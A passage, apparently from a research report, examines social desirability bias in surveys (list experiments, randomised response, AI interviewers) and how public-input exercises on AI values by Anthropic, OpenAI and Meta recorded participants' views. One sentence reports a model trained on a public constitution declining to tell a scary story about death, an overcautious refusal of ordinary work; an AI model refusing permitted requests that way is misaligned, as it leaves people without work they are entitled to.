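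*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) collects studies that compare each person's survey answer with the truth about that person. Comparing only totals can hide errors that cancel out. If 100 of 1,000 students cheated on a test and 100 say they did, the survey looks accurate, even if 50 of the cheats lied and 50 honest students misread the question.

### Three motives for a false answer

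Bursztyn and colleagues trace social desirability bias to three motives. The first is to avoid material harm, since a respondent may fear a fine, the loss of a benefit or trouble with an employer if the answer gets out. Anonymity removes this fear only if she believes in it, and she has some reason to doubt it. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that a five-digit postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of Americans. Organisers who collect such details to check that a sample is representative weaken the promise of anonymity if they then publish the data.

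The second motive is social image, the wish to avoid others' bad opinion, including the researcher's. Anonymity should help with this too, if people trust it.

Anonymity cannot remove the discomfort of admitting something to oneself. A woman who thinks of herself as even-handed may not want to notice that she would let a chatbot write a leaflet for open borders but not one against immigration. She would avoid saying so even if nobody else could ever see her answer. In Kuran's account, the discomfort of being untrue to oneself pulls people towards honesty, but here the wish to think well of oneself pulls them away from it.

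### What the records show

The table gives results for direct questions in six of the studies that Bursztyn and colleagues reviewed.

| Behaviour | Did it | Said they did | Denied it, among those who did | Answers matching the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in an online prediction game | 24% | 2% | 90% | 79% |
| Business tax evasion, Uganda | 43% | 9% | 85% | 60% |
| Smoking, female soldiers | 26% | 19% | 33% | 89% |
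| Not voting, UK, 2017 | 13% | 10% | 27% | 95% |
| Not voting, Norway, 1969–2021 | 14% | 11% | 26% | 96% |
| Smoking during pregnancy | 15% | 13% | 18% | 96% |

If people had merely forgotten or misread the question, innocent people would have confessed about as often as guilty people denied. But no more than 5% of the innocent confessed in any of these studies. The errors tend to make respondents look better, which is good evidence that most of them come from social desirability bias.

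The last column can make answers look more truthful than they are. Norwegian answers about voting matched the register 96% of the time, but 86% of the respondents had voted, so a researcher could have been right 86% of the time by assuming that everyone had. About one in four of the respondents who hadn't voted said they had. Answers also matched the register considerably less often in some groups, such as young people with little education.

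The Ugandan figure says little about anonymous forms. Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025), in *Lies in disguise*, matched interviews with businesses in Kampala to the records of two tax authorities. Interviewers first confirmed that they had found the right firm, so the owners had an obvious reason to fear a material cost. The cheating game is more worrying for anyone who relies on private questionnaires. It took place online, where players risked little beyond perhaps their payment, and 90% of the cheats still denied it. (The researchers had to infer the amount of cheating from the group's results, so this figure is less direct than the others.)

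A Norwegian experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of an interviewer. After the 2019 local elections, Øyvin Kleven and Tove Bergseteren randomly assigned people to a phone interview or a web form. On the phone, 4.2% of respondents said they had voted when they had not, compared with 2.8% on the web. Removing the interviewer cut overreporting by about a third. Honest mistakes probably explain little of what remained, since only 0.3% of respondents in either format said they had not voted when they had. The rest could come from self-image or from distrust of the form.

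### Hiding the answer in a count

A list experiment protects respondents by asking how many items on a list apply to them, not which ones. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless items (liking coffee, owning a pet, having travelled abroad). The other sees the same three items and a sensitive one, having used illicit drugs. If the first group averages 1.8 items and the second averages 2.3, the researcher attributes the extra 0.5 to the sensitive item and estimates that 50% of respondents have used drugs. Nobody can tell whether one person's count of three includes drug use.

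The subtraction works only if the fourth item does not change people's answers to the other three, and if they count honestly. If all four items apply to someone, an honest count of four reveals their answer to the fourth. Designers therefore look for three harmless items that rarely all apply to the same person. The method also does not remove the motive to protect one's self-image, since respondents still have to decide whether to count the fourth item.

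Hiding individual answers makes the estimate much less precise. If each harmless item in the example applied to 60% of people, independently of the others, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question. In Braghieri's experiment, an audience would have lowered the share of people expressing a view from 45% to 40%. A list experiment would need roughly 10,000 respondents to detect a difference of that size reliably.

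Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against individual records. Respondents in a list experiment give only a count, which doesn't reveal any one person's answer, so the researchers used the records to separate people who had done the thing from those who hadn't and made an estimate for each group. One of the studies, by Patrick Kuhn and Nick Vivyan, looked at voting in Britain and New Zealand. In Britain, the list experiment estimated non-voting at 14%, closer to the true 13% than the 10% from the direct question. But it missed 43% of the non-voters and counted 8% of the voters as non-voters, and these errors largely cancelled out. Its accuracy was 87%, the same as if the researchers had assumed that everyone voted.

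Kuhn and Vivyan's evidence suggests that some respondents gave a reasonable-looking number without counting. This can produce a false finding. Suppose some people always report about half the items they see. They average 1.5 on the short list and 2 on the long one, so the researcher concludes that half of them have used drugs. If a fifth of respondents did this and nobody in the sample had ever used drugs, the survey would still estimate that 10% had.

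### Hiding the answer behind a coin

Stanley Warner introduced the randomised response technique in 1965. In a simple version, each respondent privately flips a coin. Those who flip heads answer the sensitive question truthfully, and those who flip tails say "yes" regardless. If 20 of 100 people say "no", those 20 must have flipped heads. About 50 people flipped heads, so about 30 of them truthfully said "yes". The estimated share of people whose true answer is "yes" is therefore 30 out of 50, or 60%.

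Randomised response depends on innocent people saying "yes" when the coin flip requires it. If ten out of 100 participants flip tails but say "no" anyway, the number of "no" answers rises from 20 to 30 and the estimate falls from 60% to 40%. Enough refusals can push it below zero. In a study by Leslie John and colleagues, 23% of participants lied about where they were, and 19% admitted it when asked directly. The randomised response estimate was minus 26%.

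The same researchers found that the procedure made the question seem more sensitive. People who had not been worried may start to wonder why their answers need to be protected by a coin flip. In experiments by Elisabeth Coutts and Ben Jann, more than 79% of respondents said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the technique to keep them completely anonymous.

Randomised response helped in some studies. Among people known to have committed social security fraud, 25% confessed in a face-to-face interview, and 43% and 49% did under two versions of randomised response. Only 19% confessed to a computer, but that group had just 47 people, so the difference from the interview could easily be chance. These results overstate how well the technique works, because everyone in the sample had committed fraud and so no innocent person could confess by mistake.

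### When a higher estimate is no more accurate

Most researchers have no records to check answers against, so they judge a technique by whether it gets more admissions than a direct question. List experiments and randomised response both do well on average by this standard. One meta-analysis found that randomised response raised reports of stigmatised behaviour by 11 percentage points. The Ugandan study shows how this standard can mislead.

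| Method | Estimated evasion (true rate 43%) | Reported rate among evaders | Reported rate among honest firms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 9% | 15% | 5% | 60% |
| List experiment | 20% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| Randomised response | 30% | 35% | 27% | 57% |

A researcher without access to the tax records would choose randomised response, which came closest to the truth. But compared with the direct question, it raised the reported rate by 20 points among evaders and by 22 points among honest firms. For the list, the increases were 10 and 11 points. Neither technique made the answers any better at telling evaders from honest firms. All the extra "confessions" could have come from confusion that affected both groups alike. (Bursztyn and colleagues give the list's false positives, honest firms counted as evaders, as about 18% in their text and 16% in an appendix. The lower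 figure fits the study's other numbers.)

Markhof and colleagues conclude that the indirect methods reduced lying but increased mistakes by a similar amount. Further experiments supported this by showing that making a question slightly more complex caused many more mistakes. They also tried the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. It needs no external record, so in principle it can be used for questions about opinions. In Uganda it produced an estimate of 10% with 58% accuracy, no better than asking directly.

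The Cheat Sheet's *Research*, a newsletter article about academic misconduct, describes a Japanese study in which indirect questioning put cheating with ChatGPT at nearly three times the rate that students admitted. The students may well have been hiding their cheating. But indirect questioning can raise an estimate without making the answers more accurate, as randomised response did in Uganda, where it more than tripled the estimate.

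The setting may be partly to blame. Interviewers in Kampala varied in how carefully they followed the procedures, and a well-tested online form with a practice question might do better. Anyone who wants to use a list or a coin still has to show that their respondents can follow the instructions.

### Assurances, forgiving wording and stories

Simpler techniques, such as promising anonymity, confuse fewer people. Tourangeau and Yan's review *Sensitive questions in surveys* (2007) supports the general idea that misreporting depends largely on the situation, including the survey's design. However, Bursztyn and colleagues consider the evidence on privacy limited. People seem more willing to admit drug use when a researcher assures them of anonymity, but anyone can make that promise, and emphasising it too much can suggest there is something to worry about. The evidence is stronger for leaving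 out the interviewer and the identifying questions than for assuring people of privacy.

Forgiving wording tells respondents that an awkward answer is normal. A question about health advice might begin, "People vary in how closely they follow public-health recommendations." Experiments with such wording have had mixed results. In one, face-saving answer options modestly improved the accuracy of reported voting. Another found no consistent benefit across four topics, which included drink-driving and cheating on a partner. A third found no overall effect of a forgiving introduction to questions about sexual media, though people who cared most about making a good impression did report more. The wording can also push people toward the awkward answer by hinting that the researcher expects it. This is a serious drawback for opinion questions, because a preamble saying that many people want chatbots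 to write political leaflets is partly an argument for letting them do so.

Vignettes don't require respondents to admit to a bias. Each respondent judges a short story in which the researcher randomly varies one detail. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of a parent who leaves two small children at home for three months to work abroad. If half the respondents read about a mother and half about a father, a difference in approval reveals a double standard that few people would admit to. The same design could be used with the two leaflets, with half the respondents judging a chatbot that writes the leaflet against immigration and half judging one that writes the leaflet for open borders. Because each respondent sees only one version, they don't have to notice their own inconsistency, so vignettes might avoid the problem of self-image. There is little direct evidence that they do, and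 they measure a group's double standard without showing which individuals hold it.

### Asking students about each other

Researchers can also get around embarrassment by asking people about others. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use of AI and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but students put the figure for their peers at about 90%. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas reports that students typically said their peers used AI four to five days a week, while the most common answer about their own use was zero to one.

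The 30-point gap has at least two possible explanations. Students may hide their own AI use, or they may overestimate everyone else's. Imas thinks true use is closer to 90%, but accepts that nobody knows the actual figure. A third of users would have denied using AI if the true rate were 90%, and a fifth if it were 75%. Neither rate of denial would be unusual compared with the quarter of Norwegian non-voters who said they had voted.

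To choose between the explanations, the researchers showed the results to a second sample of 98 undergraduates and asked why the gap existed. Most cited shame and fear of seeming lazy or unable to do the work. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these students were also guessing about other people. If students misjudge how much their peers use AI, they may also misjudge how ashamed those peers are.

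Students may also overestimate how much their peers use ChatGPT, because a laptop showing it in a lecture is easier to notice than a student working without it. The Hechinger Report notes that students often overestimate their peers' drinking and drug use as well.

The wording of the question could also matter. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of the students said that the average student uses AI. If the question was worded that way, the two figures measure different things. When 60% of students use AI, the average student is a user, and every student could correctly say so. This objection applies less to the answers about days per week.

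In a direct survey at another selective American college, Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found that over 80% of students reported using AI for academic work. Those students may have been more honest or may have used AI more, and the survey doesn't show which.

Asking about others works better when people know the group well. Mirta Galesic and colleagues improved election predictions by asking voters how their social circle intended to vote. But few people know what their friends think about how a chatbot should treat political leaflets. They would have to guess, and where there is pluralistic ignorance, they would repeat the shared mistake. Small changes of wording can also shift the answers. When Markhof and colleagues asked business owners about other firms, switching between "comply" and "not comply" moved the average guess by 8.9 points.

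### Talking to a machine

Organisers can now have a language model conduct interviews, and people might be franker with it than with a human interviewer because it will not think less of them. According to a summary by the software vendor Causal Map, an often-cited 2014 study by Gale Lucas and colleagues found that people in a health screening were less afraid to disclose things, and worried less about the impression they made, when they believed the interviewer was automated.

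Newer studies mostly measure how comfortable people feel or how much they say. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that most people in an American panel felt at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human on subjects such as crime and personal finances. But nobody in the first wave and only six people in the second said they were more comfortable with the AI.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to type their answers to either a trained human interviewer or a small language model. The interviews were about seeking academic help, including times when students needed help and didn't ask. Students wrote 65% more text per interview with the model, mainly because it asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers. Their individual answers to the model were, if anything, shorter.

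Both groups had a button for skipping a question. Five of the 20 students talking to the AI used it, 22 times in all, and none of the 21 talking to a human did. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less awkward socially, though the students may have grown tired of its follow-up questions. If the first explanation is right, the skips are useful, because a visible refusal misleads a researcher less than a polite evasion. The study did not measure whether either group answered more truthfully.

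*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests that they may be particularly useful for sensitive topics such as money and sexuality, where people might give a human interviewer a more respectable answer. In *The Impact Of Voice Interfaces On Strategic Misreporting During Self-Disclosure* (2026), Grau, Zierau and Blohm asked 155 people about their health habits. Those who spoke gave less flattering accounts of their good habits than those who typed, perhaps because they had less time to polish their answers. Accounts of bad habits did not differ significantly between the two groups.

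An interview can also change the opinions it is supposed to record. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people gave a chatbot more detailed answers about politics than in an ordinary survey. Explaining their reasons seemed to polarise their views slightly.

The slides for *Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya* describe a larger test, in which a team in Kenya plans to assign 800 people to a phone call from a human or an AI and compare several indicators of honesty. The slides already state that people disclose more honestly to AI, and the company behind them sells AI interviewing. For now, Bursztyn and colleagues still seem right that nobody knows whether AI interviewers weaken or strengthen social desirability bias.

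### No register of opinions

All the checks against records concern things people did. A register can show whether a woman voted, but no record shows what she really thinks an AI model should do. Her chat history would not settle it, because she might ask a chatbot for erotica and sincerely believe it should refuse, just as a smoker can support a smoking ban.

Attitude researchers therefore compare one way of asking with another. Szeitl, Ságvári and Messing (2026), in *Responding as Expected?*, did this with the European Social Survey, which has used both face-to-face interviews and forms that people complete alone. Reported attitudes to immigrants and to gay and lesbian people differed between the two, even after weighting to make the samples comparable. The format also changed how attitudes were related to respondents' demographic characteristics. A difference between graduates and non-graduates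 in an interview survey, for example, could partly reflect how each group behaves in front of an interviewer.

List experiments can measure attitudes as well as behaviour, but there seems to be no published one on how the public thinks AI should behave. *Hidden Topics* (2026) gives lists to language models to probe the models' own hidden evaluations. The nearest study of people, a survey of more than 95,000 American students led by Igor Chirikov, used an indirect method to ask about behaviour, in this case cheating with AI. Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the University of California, reports that at least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it. Chirikov points out that students could report cheating only if they recognised it as cheating.

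Without direct evidence, we can only form a rough expectation from the three motives. Few people would lose money or a job over an anonymous opinion about chatbots, so surveys about voting are probably a better guide than surveys about tax evasion. Suppose 45% of people hold the less respectable view about a leaflet, and a quarter of them deny it even in private, as a quarter of Norwegian non-voters did. A private questionnaire would then show support of about 34%, a larger distortion than Braghieri found from adding an audience. This is close to a worst case, because nearly everyone agrees that voting is respectable. On most questions about AI, people don't agree on which answer is respectable, so those who misreport their views would do so in different directions.

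Asking in several ways can show whether the answers depend on the method. Markhof and colleagues recommend combining the results in one statistical model, so that the margin of error includes the disagreement between methods. But all the methods can still be wrong. In Uganda the true figure was 43%, above the 95% confidence intervals for the direct question (7–11%), the list (16–24%) and randomised response (24–36%).

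## What public exercises on AI values have recorded

The organisers of a public input process can record who spoke, who stayed silent and whose views reached the final text, although they have no register against which to check what people really think about chatbots. AI companies took part in all four exercises in the table. The organisers of these exercises published much more about what participants concluded than about whose views reached the final text.

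| Exercise | Participants | What they saw of one another | Published about unequal voice or candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Written statements without names | Totals of votes and statements, with no results by type of participant |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Nothing | Make-up of the sample, with agreement reported by topic |
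| Meta forum on AI wearables, November 2025 | 319 Americans | A small group on live video | Ratings of the discussion, and opinions by gender, age, education and type of area |
| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | A small group on live video | Overall findings only, in the public summaries |

### From 1,127 statements to 75 rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation, used Polis to collect rules for a chatbot from the public. A survey company picked participants to match American adults on age, gender, income and region. The company did not track race, and *Collective Constitutional AI* does not list education among the matched characteristics.

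Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this requirement, people sent in confused or irrelevant statements. The researchers assumed that the requirement would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than recently reading about AI and discussing it, and people who have done both are probably better educated than average.

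Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could write one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They cast 34 votes on average, so a lot of them probably stopped soon after they were allowed to write.

The researchers did not report how many people wrote anything. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which could mean that nearly everyone wrote one. But if the usual Polis ratio of about ten voters to each writer applied, about 100 people wrote 11 statements each and everyone else only voted. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Export*, Polis records how many statements each participant submits, and the researchers released their data, so an outsider could probably find the answer. (The totals may include people whom the researchers later excluded. At 34 votes each, the 38,252 votes would require about 1,125 participants, not 1,002.)

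CIP moderated the statements by itself, keeping 275 and removing about three-quarters. The removed statements were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Neither the paper nor Anthropic's blog post, also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives a count for each reason. If most of the removed statements were duplicates, the range of ideas may have barely changed. But a rule against offensive statements excludes the views of some people with unpopular opinions, and a rule against bad phrasing probably affects people with less education most. CIP limited these losses by rewriting statements where it could, for example changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

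CIP also removed some clear requests because they did not suit the training method. One participant wanted AI to report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. Another wanted to keep people with criminal records from using AI. These deletions made sense for training a model, but someone who reads only the final list won't learn that anyone made these requests.

The researchers did not break down the results by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for any group. Their account therefore can't show whether poorer participants lost more of their statements than richer ones.

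### A veto for each opinion group

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement on what they call group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution.

| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|
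| 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Yes |
| 95% | 80% | 0.76 | Yes |
| 100% | 70% | 0.70 | No |
| 80% | 80% | 0.64 | No |

A rule needed the support of both groups, so either could block it, however small that group was. This protects a minority from rules it dislikes, but a minority that wants a rule of its own has to win over the majority first. That can happen, and the final text includes a rule about accessibility for people with disabilities.

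Most of the contested ideas did not make it into the final rules. The researchers dropped two statements for lack of consensus, one putting the common good above individual preferences and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. They had started the exercise with 21 example statements of their own and labelled eight of them as potentially controversial. Only one of the eight, a statement against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart among the 75 final rules. The statements on free speech, marginalised communities, historical injustice, democracy and non-Western perspectives have none.

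The score also counts only the people who click "agree", so a pass lowers it as much as a disagreement does. Suppose 90% of each group privately support a statement, but a tenth of those supporters click "pass" because the subject makes them uneasy. Agreement falls to 81% in each group and the score falls from 0.81 to 0.66, so the rule fails even if nobody votes against it. The researchers did not analyse which statements people tended to pass on, though their published data would allow it.

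The researchers chose the cut-off mainly to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, rather than to reflect how much agreement a rule ought to have. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution, then accepted the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95. They thought training was less likely to go wrong with a text of similar length.

Chance must also have determined whether some statements met the cut-off. If participants had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each would have received about 139, or 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. With that many votes, a statement that 85% of each group supported would have a true score of 0.72 and a margin of error of about 0.10. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close enough to the cut-off that a different sample could have reversed the result.

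The researchers found little polarisation and suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. Participants broadly agreed when they voted on the statements they saw, but most of the statements were very general. Someone who wants a chatbot to write an anti-immigration leaflet and someone who wants it to refuse can both agree that AI should be respectful. The researchers accept that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

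Even vague rules can change a model's behaviour when a company trains it on them. The public constitution favours the reply that is "least scary", and the model Anthropic trained on it declined to tell a scary story about death, while a model trained on Anthropic's own list of rules told one.

### Ranking replies alone

OpenAI's participants ranked replies on their own. They had to read English but could explain their rankings in their native language, which helped people who read English better than they write it. People who cannot read English still could not take part, and in countries such as Chile, India and Japan they are probably less educated than those who can.

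OpenAI compared people's rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model apply the document to rank the same replies. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI describes its data as pairwise preferences, and if it counted pairs of replies, random ranking would produce 50% agreement. The 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training had used data on human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the Spec's wording.

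An average of 80% can hide a dissatisfied minority. The average would be 80% if everyone agreed with the Spec on 80% of comparisons, but also if four-fifths of people agreed on 90% and the remaining fifth on only 40%. OpenAI reports agreement by section of the Spec but not by education, gender or country, and it left the study of disagreement among participants to later research.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, where few people have anything to hide. The gaps were mostly on politics, sex and conspiracy theories, where people's candour is most doubtful. Ranking offers some protection from embarrassment, because participants don't have to say outright that they want a chatbot to write erotica. But they also had to justify their rankings in writing, and some may have chosen rankings that were easier to defend.

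Suppose 55% of participants privately prefer a sexually explicit reply to a cautious one, but a fifth of them rank the cautious reply higher because it looks better. The explicit reply then wins only 44% of the rankings. OpenAI would see a false majority for the cautious reply, which would look like opposition to its policy if the Spec favours the explicit reply and support if the Spec favours the cautious one. Misreporting could therefore create an apparent gap between the Spec and public preferences or conceal a real one, and because OpenAI asked in only one way, it cannot tell from its results which happened.

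OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for disagreements, proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported the intent of those changes, contradicted it or did not address it. The researcher noticed that participants would value a model that recognised indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

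The second method may give more weight to articulate people. A long explanation of why a chatbot should stay neutral counts as evidence for or against a proposal, while "I just like this one better" probably counts as no comment, although the two people's rankings are equally valid. Sanders's complaint about people who are good at giving reasons would therefore apply even to an exercise with no spoken discussion.

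OpenAI's staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks the data could not show. A participant judging one political message, for instance, has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends targeted versions to millions of people. This is a good reason for a company to review participants' preferences before acting on them. But OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

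### A forum on AI glasses

Meta has worked with Stanford on a series of deliberative polls. The first on generative AI had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the deliberation lab. The 2024 forum had about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

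In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI wearables, mainly glasses that can see and record their surroundings. They met in small groups on live video, where software managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet people to contribute.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that over 90% of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part. This does not show that everyone spoke. Software also moderated "Shaping Our Future", and men still talked much more than women there.

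Another 20%, or about 64 people, agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They may have meant its efforts to make groups consider opposing arguments, which most participants noticed. Still, some people who suspect a moderator of taking sides may be careful about what they say.

The lab's report compares opinions by age and gender, but it does not give speaking time by gender, education or any other characteristic. People of different ages did not differ significantly on any proposal before or after the forum, and neither did men and women. So even if men talked more, this probably did little to skew the opinions the groups heard.

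The results for education are harder to interpret. Before the forum, people with different levels of education differed significantly on one proposal, and afterwards on seven. A difference is counted once it crosses the threshold for statistical significance, however little it has grown, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that the discussion drove people apart. The lab also found no significant difference between any two education levels.

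The report gives both sets of averages for only one proposal, that companies should decide how people use AI glasses at work and school. Participants rated it from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more support.

| Education | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 1.77 | 1.65 | −0.12 |
| High school | 4.77 | 5.31 | +0.54 |
| Vocational training or associate's degree | 3.16 | 3.51 | +0.35 |
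| Bachelor's degree or higher | 2.93 | 4.05 | +1.12 |
| Everyone | 3.55 | 4.17 | +0.62 |

Graduates' views changed most, moving towards those of people who had stopped at high school. The gap between the two groups shrank from 1.84 points to 1.26, even though the statistical evidence for a difference by education grew stronger. The graduates had started below the overall average and the average rose, so the sample moved away from their starting view. The graduates therefore did not dominate on this proposal, at least across the whole sample. The domination measure requires results for each small group, which the report doesn't include.

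The top row deserves little weight because people without a high school diploma made up 4.3% of participants, or about 14 people, so one of them could move the average by more than half a point. Ratings of the seven proposals also don't rise or fall steadily with education. People who had stopped at high school gave the highest rating on all seven, and people without a diploma gave the lowest on five. Splitting participants at the median education level would put these two groups together and hide the largest disagreement in the data.

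Urban, suburban and rural participants, by contrast, differed on ten proposals before the forum and two afterwards. The lab published averages for five of the ten, and these do not suggest that rural participants generally gave way to city residents. City residents were the most favourable on all five. The overall average fell towards the rural view on three, including two about glasses that decide when to record. It rose towards the urban view on one and barely moved on the other.

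In the questionnaires, the share of participants with no opinion on whether glasses should always be on and decide for themselves what to capture fell from 13.3% beforehand to 3.9% afterwards. Opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. A listener might have mistaken some quiet participants in the first session for dissenters afraid to speak, when they were still undecided.

The lab also surveyed a control group that did not attend, both times. It reports that the two groups were similar at the start, but it does not report how the control group's opinions changed, so readers cannot tell how much of any shift came from the discussion. No one asked participants whether they had held something back.

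### Two countries and six companies

The Industry-Wide Forum used the same format to ask about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as taking part. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, though less so if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language.

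Neither summary mentions speaking time or self-censorship. Analysts would need to examine the results from the two countries separately, because different traits confer status in each. An analyst who looked only at gender, education and income might miss the effects of caste or language in an Indian group.

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which advised the first forum, also runs its own consultations, called Global Dialogues. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, CIP announced a round on what the world wants from AI agents.

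### Assemblies, users and stand-ins

Local governments have started to hold citizens' assemblies on AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how the county should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that together they put in more than 1,000 hours. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus.

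At least 15 proposals therefore failed. To judge whether the assembly served all its members equally, an outsider would need to know who supported them, which a list of approved recommendations does not show. A failed proposal would be worth a closer look if most of the less educated members supported it and most of the graduates opposed it, but not if nearly everyone disliked it.

Anthropic has since gathered opinions on a much larger scale. In March 2026 it published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. They came from 159 countries, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report*. But all of them had accepted an invitation to take part, and a large sample reduces random error without correcting for who volunteers. People who avoid chatbots because they distrust them would not appear in the study.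 It also asked what users wanted from AI in general, not which rules AI should follow. Askell and colleagues credit many people at Anthropic and elsewhere, as well as several Claude models, for the current constitution.

Another approach, tested in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026), is to have AI agents each represent one person in a discussion of AI policy. The agents shifted policies towards the preferences of the people they represented, but they had more influence when they were instructed to be wordier or less cooperative.

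This is a clearer link between talking and influence than Kim found among people. An agent can't be embarrassed, so it might voice an opinion its owner would keep quiet about. But the advantage could then pass from confident speakers to people who know how to instruct an agent, who may well be the same people. In a further study with 746 participants, most preferred to take part themselves, though they liked having an agent better than giving their views to a single AI model. The agents closed 82% of the gap in fairness ratings between the single model and taking part in person.

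### When the company picks the questions

A company can influence the result of an exercise by choosing what to ask. Anthropic asked people to pick rules for its chatbot but did not ask whether it should build one. *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that the exercise did not cover how AI companies make decisions or how anyone should govern them, and that it could distract from those subjects. OpenAI also acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback.

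The wearables forum is a more commercial example, since Meta sells AI glasses. Participants considered whether users, companies, governments or the AI assistant should decide how people use the glasses, and whether there should be any rules. None of the proposals in the report would have kept the glasses off the market. Each question about whether participants would share personal data included the phrase "if beneficial to you" and a specific benefit, such as help with managing money. People might have answered differently if each question had also included a risk.

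Examples can steer people too. Seven of the 21 statements that opened the Anthropic exercise drew on the company's constitution. The researchers doubt that these made much difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. But those voters could then write statements that later participants read, so the influence could have spread indirectly.

Participants may also adjust what they say for the company that invited them, either softening their criticism or exaggerating it to get the company's attention. None of the published accounts describes an experiment to measure this. A simple one could tell half the participants that a company wants their views and the other half that a university does.

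Organisers reply that outsiders check their work. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials for the wearables forum. Reviewers for the Industry-Wide Forum included CIP, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions, and some of them also answered participants' questions. Anthropic left moderation to CIP. Such vetting can catch a one-sided briefing, but reviewers given a finished agenda are less likely to ask why a subject is missing.

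The reviewers also come from a small group of organisations. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran the 2023 exercise with Anthropic. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* describes an earlier exercise on AI risks, which CIP ran with OpenAI as a "committed audience". CIP then advised the Industry-Wide Forum, vetted its materials and became a partner. It makes sense for companies to keep asking CIP, because few organisations have this experience, but a reviewer who hopes to work with the same companies again has some reason to be gentle. Malkin and Alnemr take a more detached view in a technical paper comparing the purpose, remit and outcomes of deliberative projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

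Published data is the stronger part of the reply to critics. Anthropic and CIP released the votes and statements from before and after processing, so critics can apply a different cut-off and see which rules would have survived. OpenAI released its participants' responses, and CIP's report on AI risks lists the least popular statements as well as the most popular. This data can reveal biased moderation or a badly chosen threshold, but not opinions that participants never expressed or answers to questions they weren't asked.

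The results offer some reassurance about the sponsor's influence. Meta presumably has an interest in glasses that can do more without asking, yet after the discussion only 16.0% of participants supported glasses that are always on and decide what to record. Support for leaving control with the user rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. A company that wanted only favorable answers would be unlikely to have published these results. But the sponsor's influence would be greatest in the choice of agenda, and the results cannot rule out influence there.

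An independent assembly like the one Landemore proposes would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but someone would still have to write the questions, choose the experts and decide which statements were irrelevant.

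## Trials of ways to make discussion more equal and candid

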